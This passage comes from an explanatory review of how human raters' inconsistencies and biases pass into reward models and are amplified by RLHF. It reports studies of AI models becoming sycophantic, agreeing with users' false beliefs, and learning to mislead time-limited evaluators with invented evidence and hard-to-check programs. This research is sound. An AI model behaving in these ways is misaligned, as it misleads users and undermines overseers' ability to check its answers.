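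In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had given conflicting scores to the same exchange. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because the content gave people little reason to prefer anything. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

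In PluriHarms, people's ratings sometimes followed the wording of a request more than its meaning. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a score of 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. With so few pairs, this figure may not apply to other wordings, but it suggests that raters are subject to the same framing effects that psychologists find in other judgements.

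Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent scores are also skewed in one direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. For 18.6% of requests, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 will rarely give two ratings that are 15 points apart, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent. The result also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since a person can consistently apply a mistaken standard. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether filtering the raters would produce a better reward model.

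Ghafouri and colleagues argue against another possible explanation, inattention, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the type of content. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen out the least consistent people in advance.

This evidence applies less directly to the usual preference label, which records a choice between two answers rather than a score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where people have to weigh competing values. If someone has no settled preference on such a question, their label can't be a mistaken report of one. A model trained on that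 label may learn how the wording or the order of the answers influenced the choice.

### Raters under strain

A rater with a settled preference may still judge differently after hours of distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer's score depends on the rater's state as well as on the request and the answer. A reward model trained on the labels then fits an average over all the raters' states, including the strained ones.

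One proposal is that raters under strain might favour answers that offer immediate, strong emotional validation over more measured ones. This bias would differ from a taste for flattery because the answer would not have to agree with anything the user believes. The strain could come from the conversations they rank or from other work, since the same people may also label violent or abusive material for the same contractor.

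The hypothesis is untested. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and much less comes from people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions, with thresholds for how large an effect should be, and a plan for a pilot study of publicly available models. Some of the predictions require data that only companies hold. Public datasets often include the time of each label, but they do not reliably identify the rater and usually omit workload, breaks and earlier tasks. A company with those records could give a rater comparable pairs of answers before and after a period of distressing work and check whether the rater's choices shift in the predicted direction.

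## Do reward models learn the raters' mistakes?

A reward model learns from thousands of separate choices by raters one way to score answers that no rater has seen. Some of the raters' mistakes may disappear, while others may persist or grow. The model can also have biases that the raters did not.

### How a reward model learns from labels

Developers usually start from an instruction-tuned language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe. They then train it with the Bradley–Terry formula:

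probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

For each labelled pair, training tries to reduce a penalty called the loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. If the two answers have equal scores, p is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, p is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

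The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a request would not change the result. Raters would probably choose an answer with a score of 4 over one with a score of 2, but a score of 4 does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

Suppose that raters compare answers that are equally good, except that one agrees with the user and the other does not, and that they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. If d is the gap between the two scores, the average loss is

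−0.55 × ln(1 / (1 + e^−d)) − 0.45 × ln(1 / (1 + e^d)).

The average loss is lowest when the formula gives the agreeing answer a 55% chance, which happens when the gap d is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A gap of 2 would imply an 88% chance and raise the average loss from 0.69 to 1.03. Training therefore penalises a reward model for exaggerating the raters' preference as well as for missing it.

The fitted gap is 0.20 whether raters were rewarding deserved agreement or flattery, because the calculation doesn't include whether the user was right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about an idealised reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which would still give higher rewards to answers that affirm a user's false belief if raters favoured them.

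Real reward models fit their labels much less closely. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on the HH-RLHF labels. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the models four extra facts about each answer, including its length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. A model that can't predict many individual choices has to rely on patterns that recur across them, which can include the raters' systematic mistakes.

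### Comparing reward models with people

A reward model that favours long answers may have learned the raters' preference, exaggerated it or picked up a preference they did not have. To find out which, researchers need people's judgements of the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

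The researchers first had GPT-4o answer a question and rewrite its answer to add more of one feature. For example, the statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of using the original answer, so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting.

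Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness questions were mostly about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because it required expert knowledge.

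The researchers tested four reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. The table shows how often people and reward models chose the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People shared the reward models' strongest preference, which was for structured answers. This shared preference could be a mistake, since a list can make a weak argument look orderly, but the reward models did not exaggerate it. Their preference for longer answers was weaker but further from human judgement, because most people preferred the shorter version. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

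These percentages show which answer scored higher, but not by how much. In the example above, a perfectly fitted reward model would score the agreeing answer higher every time, although raters chose it only 55% of the time. A reward model can therefore look more extreme than people even when it has learned their preference exactly. But this can't explain the results for length and jargon. If most people reject the longer answer, a reward model that had learned their preference exactly would give that answer the lower score even more consistently than people reject it.

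The researchers also measured miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the human majority. It was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. For jargon, two judges who chose independently at the rates in the table would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices were no use for predicting which particular answers people would prefer. On sycophancy, people and reward models had similar overall rates but still disagreed on about 41% of the pairs, so the similar rates do not show that the reward models had learned when people welcome agreement.

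By contrast, ordinary language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

### Whose preferences were in the training data?

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, a public set of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, these shares would correspond to score gaps of about 0.64 and 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

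The labels therefore slightly favoured jargon, while the people in the experiment strongly preferred answers without it. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expert knowledge, whereas the experiment added it to answers that were already complete. Even if no rater made a mistake, a reward model could learn from the training pairs that technical words are a sign of quality, which is often true, and then misjudge an answer that has the words without the extra knowledge.

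Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people in the experiment and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may magnify small imbalances in their training labels.

They describe the preferred answers in the training data as human choices, but most were not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of the labels for the collection's 81,973 pairs. (The experiment used a slightly smaller revision.)

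| Who or what labelled the pairs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Only 7,221 pairs in the human share, about 9% of the whole collection, come from people's ratings of how helpful the answers were. For the other 6,709, the developers applied a rule that ranks refusal above compliance for harmful requests and compliance above refusal for harmless ones. A bias in this collection may therefore have started with ArmoRM, and a reward model trained on the collection could copy it without any further contribution from people.

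The collection also contains a clerical error. *RM-R1* (2025), which describes another reward model, reports that in about 30% of the pairs, mostly on mathematics and code, the rejected answer contains a stray formatting marker that the preferred answer lacks. A reward model can get all of these pairs right by detecting the marker, without learning anything about mathematics or code.

Changing the training data changed the biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon, vagueness or another feature to rejected answers, then trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no change in performance on a general test of reward models. The fall for length was 3 points and could be due to chance. For structure and sycophancy, the models had not been favouring the feature more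 than people did, so the extra training overcorrected and disagreement rose slightly.

This method requires researchers to know which features to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a system to describe what drives a reward model's scores. It then adds the superficial features this system identifies to rejected answers and retrains the reward model in the same way.

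### Rewards for sounding certain

Confident wording is a clearer case of a reward model having the same bias as its labels, but much more strongly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. The answers contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", so none could be factually right or wrong. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

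The researchers then examined four datasets used to train that reward model. Hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. Emphatic text had no advantage over plain text, so the labels show a mild bias against hedging rather than a preference for displays of certainty. The reward model ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order.

The sizes were very different. If "9% less often" means a split of roughly 45 to 55, the matching score gap would be about 0.2. The actual gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.89, which implies that raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. Part of this difference probably comes from the test, which scored bare opening phrases. The training data contained complete answers, where many other qualities also influence the choice, and a reward model's scores can be erratic on unfamiliar text.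 One of the four datasets was also synthetic, so its labels are weaker evidence about people.

Leng and colleagues took pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version of an answer over an otherwise identical low-confidence version, even when the answer was bad. They also chose the worse of two different answers much more often when it had a high score and the better one had a low score. The models tested included ArmoRM, which labelled most of the Skywork collection.

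Raters are unlikely to have taught this preference directly, because preference datasets generally contain no numerical confidence scores. The reward models may have extended the raters' mild dislike of hedging to low confidence scores. They may also have learned from ordinary text that high numbers tend to accompany good things. Leng and colleagues did not test these explanations, but they showed that further training can correct the preference. They trained a reward model on answers with random confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Afterwards it favoured low confidence when the answer was bad, and its choices between answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

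### Which biases remain in newer reward models?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for known biases. Four are recent and score near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder version of the standard test. The fifth is the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues studied. Most of the tests used questions with a known correct answer, so the researchers could identify errors without asking people for their preferences. The results show whether a reward model is wrong, but not whether raters would have made the same mistakes.

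All five reward models still penalized hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, every model preferred the one without the hedge, although admitting doubt would have been more honest.

Trying to correct for raters' preference for long answers can give a reward model the opposite bias. The researchers collected wrong and right solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 and 171 words, then expanded the right ones to an average of 477 words. The OpenAssistant model did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths, but often chose the right one once it was longer. Several of the newer models became more likely to choose a wrong solution when the right one was long. Their developers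 had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, and added a user's suggested answer to each one. The table shows how often the reward model then scored the suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | User suggested a wrong answer | User suggested the right answer |
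|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant | 63% | 60% |

Because the models had answered every question correctly before the suggestion, the first column should be 0% and the second 100%. The OpenAssistant model agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong, so its knowledge of the answer had almost no effect once someone made a suggestion. The Allen AI model nearly always chose the right answer when the user did, but it abandoned the right answer more than half the time when the user was wrong. A test that only measured how often it agreed with correct users would not have revealed this.

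The researchers also found two biases that are harder to connect with raters. An answer's position in a list of options affected how often the reward model chose it, by 2% to 28% depending on the model. The OpenAssistant model, for example, favoured the last option. Rewards were also related to writing style. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how typical a text was of that model compared with the others. The average correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1, but for particular pairs of reward model and language model it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. A reward model with this bias could favour familiar phrasing from another AI system, whatever the content.

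### Removing a bias without retraining

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by changing their internal representation of an answer, which is a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for answers that had a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average for answers that did not. This gives a direction p that roughly represents the feature. If h is the list for a new answer, the corrected version is

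h − (p · h) × p,

where p has length 1 and p · h measures how much of the feature the answer contains. The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected list.

The corrections reduced the length and hedging biases, and the position bias in some of the models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all the corrections applied, so the reward models lost little general ability. The models now preferred a hedged answer to a direct one when they had ranked the answers wrongly, but still preferred the direct answer when they had ranked them correctly.

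The same method did not work for sycophancy. When it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. The researchers think that the reward models represent agreement in much the same way as useful signs of quality. This fits the evidence from preference labels, in which raters often reward agreement because the user is right. Subtracting a general tendency to agree cannot separate correct agreement from sycophancy, because that requires checking the user's claim.

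### Biases from the base model

These biases could come from pretraining as well as from the training labels, because a reward model starts as a language model that already has its own associations. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They gave each model 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked possible one-word answers by their reward scores.

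They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On questions about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

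On average, both the Gemma and Llama reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers found the same split in the language models that the reward models were built on. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before any reward training, gave to these words as answers. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The difference must therefore have appeared by the end of pretraining, before either model learned from preference labels.

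That comparison doesn't show whether reward training would remove the difference. Christian and colleagues tested this by training reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models with identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different collection, the gap shrank as the researchers increased the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two existing Gemma and Llama reward models that had learned from more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's language ability, which may have preserved its preferences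 too.

As in the cross-tuning study of cognitive biases, training on identical data did not always remove differences that came from the starting models. The experiment cannot show which pretraining texts, if any, made one favour "freedom" and the other "love". Neither answer is a mistake, since no standard makes love better than freedom. The questions allowed only one-word answers, and the researchers controlled the training data only for models with 2 or 3 billion parameters.

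Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that the base model can also affect a reward model's errors. Two of the reward models they tested came from the same developer, used the same training procedure, and had 8 billion parameters. The one built on Llama endorsed a user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the one built on Qwen did so 24% of the time. Because there was only one reward model of each kind, some of this difference could come from random variation in training.

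A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence about its raters. To attribute the bias to them, researchers would need to fit the same base model to labels with and without the suspected mistake. If the bias comes from pretraining instead, the model may still have picked it up by imitating human writing, but hiring better raters would not remove its source. The experiments with Gemma and Llama show that more labels can weaken such a bias, so developers who pay experts for a small number of careful judgements may leave more of the base model's own preferences in place.

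## What happens to rater mistakes when a model is optimised for reward?

A reward model's errors affect users only once developers train a language model to score well on it. This training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, because it pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers instead of matching how often raters chose each kind.

### How a small reward gap grows

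*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out this effect for an idealised form of RLHF. Training sets the probability of each possible answer so as to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. The number β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

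At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. This requires the quantity

reward − (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability)

to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward.

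Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores 0.20 more than every correcting one, the gap a reward model would learn from raters who chose agreement 55% of the time. With β = 5, an agreeing answer has e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.72, times the weight of a correcting answer. The new rate of agreement is

(0.30 × 2.72) / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70), or about 54%.

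The table repeats this calculation for other levels of pressure and other starting points.

| Pressure (β) | Starts at 30%, reward favours agreement by 0.20 | Starts at 1%, reward favours agreement by 0.20 | Starts at 30%, reward favours correction by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 25 | 98% | 60% | 0.3% |

In the first two columns, raters always favour agreement by 55 to 45, yet the model can end up agreeing almost every time. In the last column, raters lean slightly the other way, and the same optimisation pressure nearly eliminates agreement.

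The paper's central theorem covers any behaviour and any pattern of rewards. The change in how often a behaviour occurs equals its covariance with the weight e^(β × reward) among the starting model's answers, divided by Z. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average weight than the others. If a proportion p of the starting model's answers show the behaviour, the change is

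p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the behaviour − average weight without it) / Z.

The factor p × (1 − p) explains why a model that is already sure of its answer hardly changes. The factor is 0.21 when the model agrees 30% of the time but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1%, because there are so few agreeing answers to promote. The paper concludes that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but in the table this seems to hold only under moderate pressure, since a model that started at 1% agreement reaches 60% when β is 25.

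Real rewards vary within both the agreeing and the correcting answers, and strong optimisation favours the few that score highest. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and 10% score 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and with β = 0.5 they also have the higher average weight (1.65 against 1.35), so agreement increases. With β = 2, the few high-scoring corrections raise the average weight for correction to about 41, against about 7 for agreement, so agreement decreases. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers score exceptionally well. Measuring only the average reward can therefore give the wrong prediction for heavily optimised models.

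### Testing the prediction

The researchers measured how often rewards favour agreement by using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For example, one user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each prompt, a language model was instructed to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the error. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

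The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers tested this with best-of-N selection, which optimises for reward without further training. A language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If a share U of all possible answers score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and an answer at the median is almost never selected.

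As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it had favoured correction. The answers came from a different language model from the one used to measure the gaps, so the gaps were not limited to one model's writing. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The instructions to support or correct the user may also have changed the tone of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models could have been responding to an encouraging or assertive style, and they did not control for length. The experiment used finished reward models, so it cannot show whether the gaps came from raters or from the base models.

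### A preference for familiar text

The same reweighting can reduce the variety of a model's answers, an effect researchers call mode collapse. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same pun about a mugging every time. Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse partly to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

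Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

true quality + α × ln(probability of the answer under the base model),

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula, with the base model as the starting point, gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(β × true quality), with γ = 1 + α × β.

(They define β as the strength of the penalty instead of the pressure, so they write γ as 1 + α/β.) When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for each of them. Any positive α then shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

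Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ is 5, the first joke's probability rises to about 92%.

This could also strengthen biases that a model acquired by imitation. Suppose a base model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30%, and raters consider both equally good. With γ = 2, the share of "she" rises to 84%, although no rater preferred the stereotype itself. This result follows from Zhang and colleagues' formula, but they did not test it.

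The researchers measured the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to rate the answer with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5, another large base model.

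*Verbalized Sampling* estimates these values from the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 directly into γ would greatly exaggerate the sharpening of long answers. If the coefficient applies on the reward scale, an answer whose log-probability is 0.5 higher per token gains about 0.29 in reward. With β = 5, that would still make its weight about four times as large.

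Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear, well-organised writing is often easier to predict than confused writing, so some of the measured preference for familiar text may be justified. Even when raters prefer an answer because it is familiar, they may not be misjudging that answer. A rater who picks a familiar joke may enjoy it, and the harm appears only when thousands of people receive the same joke.

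The model retains some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

### When does the variety disappear?

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether raters' preferences are the main cause of mode collapse. If they are, most of the loss of diversity should occur when developers train on preference labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three stages of training on different data. One lost most of its diversity when it learned from example answers, while the other lost it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Both ended with similarly low diversity. On some mathematics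 and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, examined short stories written by successive versions of two small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising each token was. Training on example answers made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising and Zephyr's 24.9% less. After preference training (DPO), the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so DPO did not make the stories any less surprising by this measure. It did when surprise was measured with each family's own final model. Preference training may therefore have reinforced each family's own style rather than conventional writing in general.

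The study also tested the models as judges, since developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. When asked which of two stories was better, the trained models showed no detectable increase in preference for the more predictable one. The test used only ten writing prompts, so an increase of up to about five percentage points remains possible on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

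Other work attributes the loss of diversity to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions, every answer had the same meaning. On factual questions, though, it is often right for a model to give the same answer each time.

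Imitation can also cause a loss of variety without any bias in the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the rate at which two answers from a model match by the rate at which two human answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. On survey questions, three of four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than people. Training on more human answers moved the ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below 1.

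Skobelev and colleagues do not dispute that raters prefer familiar text. Their results suggest that more data brings a model closer to a varied population's variety when it learns by imitating that population, but not when it is optimised for a preference, because even a perfectly measured typicality bias still rewards the most conventional answer.

### Do evaluators become easier to mislead?

A reward can also favour answers that only look correct, because raters have too little time or knowledge to check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model's errors harder to detect. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

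For the reading task, the researchers compared two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments from the same kind of task and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human evaluations, close to the 0.63 between two people's evaluations.

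The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to evaluate each answer to the reading questions, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to evaluate each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluations that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
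|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgements were less accurate than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

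After training, the model invented more convincing evidence on the reading task and was less likely to contradict itself. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than optimisation itself.

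### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and disputed how realistic the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible. The code also shortened the passages given to the language model, leaving too little information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of examples. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

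They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original behaviour.

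The original researchers replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long inputs short is common in practice. They also argued that a reward model without access to the passage realistically imitates people who can't check a long document in the time available.

Both sides' results fit the amplification theorem. If a reward model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, correctness does not affect the reward, though a persuasive style may affect it strongly. Once the reward model can check the text, correct answers can score higher and optimisation can make them more common. The 2024 study is therefore better evidence about feedback from people who cannot check an answer than about RLHF in general. The replication covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming result also has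 weaknesses, because the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the highest possible satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But in a test with a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

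### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval has misled users of released products, but they distinguish between feedback from users and feedback from paid raters. The best-known case of user feedback causing trouble is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas.

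In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers.

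Changing the weights on two reward signals can change which response earns the higher reward, even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose the main reward is 0.20 higher for correction than for agreement, while user ratings are 0.30 higher for agreement. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the combined reward is 0.10 higher for correction. With equal weights, it is 0.05 higher for agreement, and further optimisation pushes the model towards agreement.

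OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release included none specifically for sycophancy. A trial that measures approval is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, since flattery can raise approval.

This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, so it is good evidence about what OpenAI changed. It is weaker evidence about how much each change contributed, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that added the user ratings without the other changes.

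*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicts that models will become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from users than on ratings from independent raters. People who rate answers to their own questions often share the misconceptions in those questions, so when they prefer answers they believe, they also prefer answers that agree with them. The paper does not test this prediction, and the preference datasets support it only partially. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreement more than HH-RLHF raters did, but only on some kinds of claim.

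### Agreement from a warm tone alone

A model can become more agreeable even if raters don't reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models on example answers written in a warmer tone. This step was supervised training and used no reward model or preference labels. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

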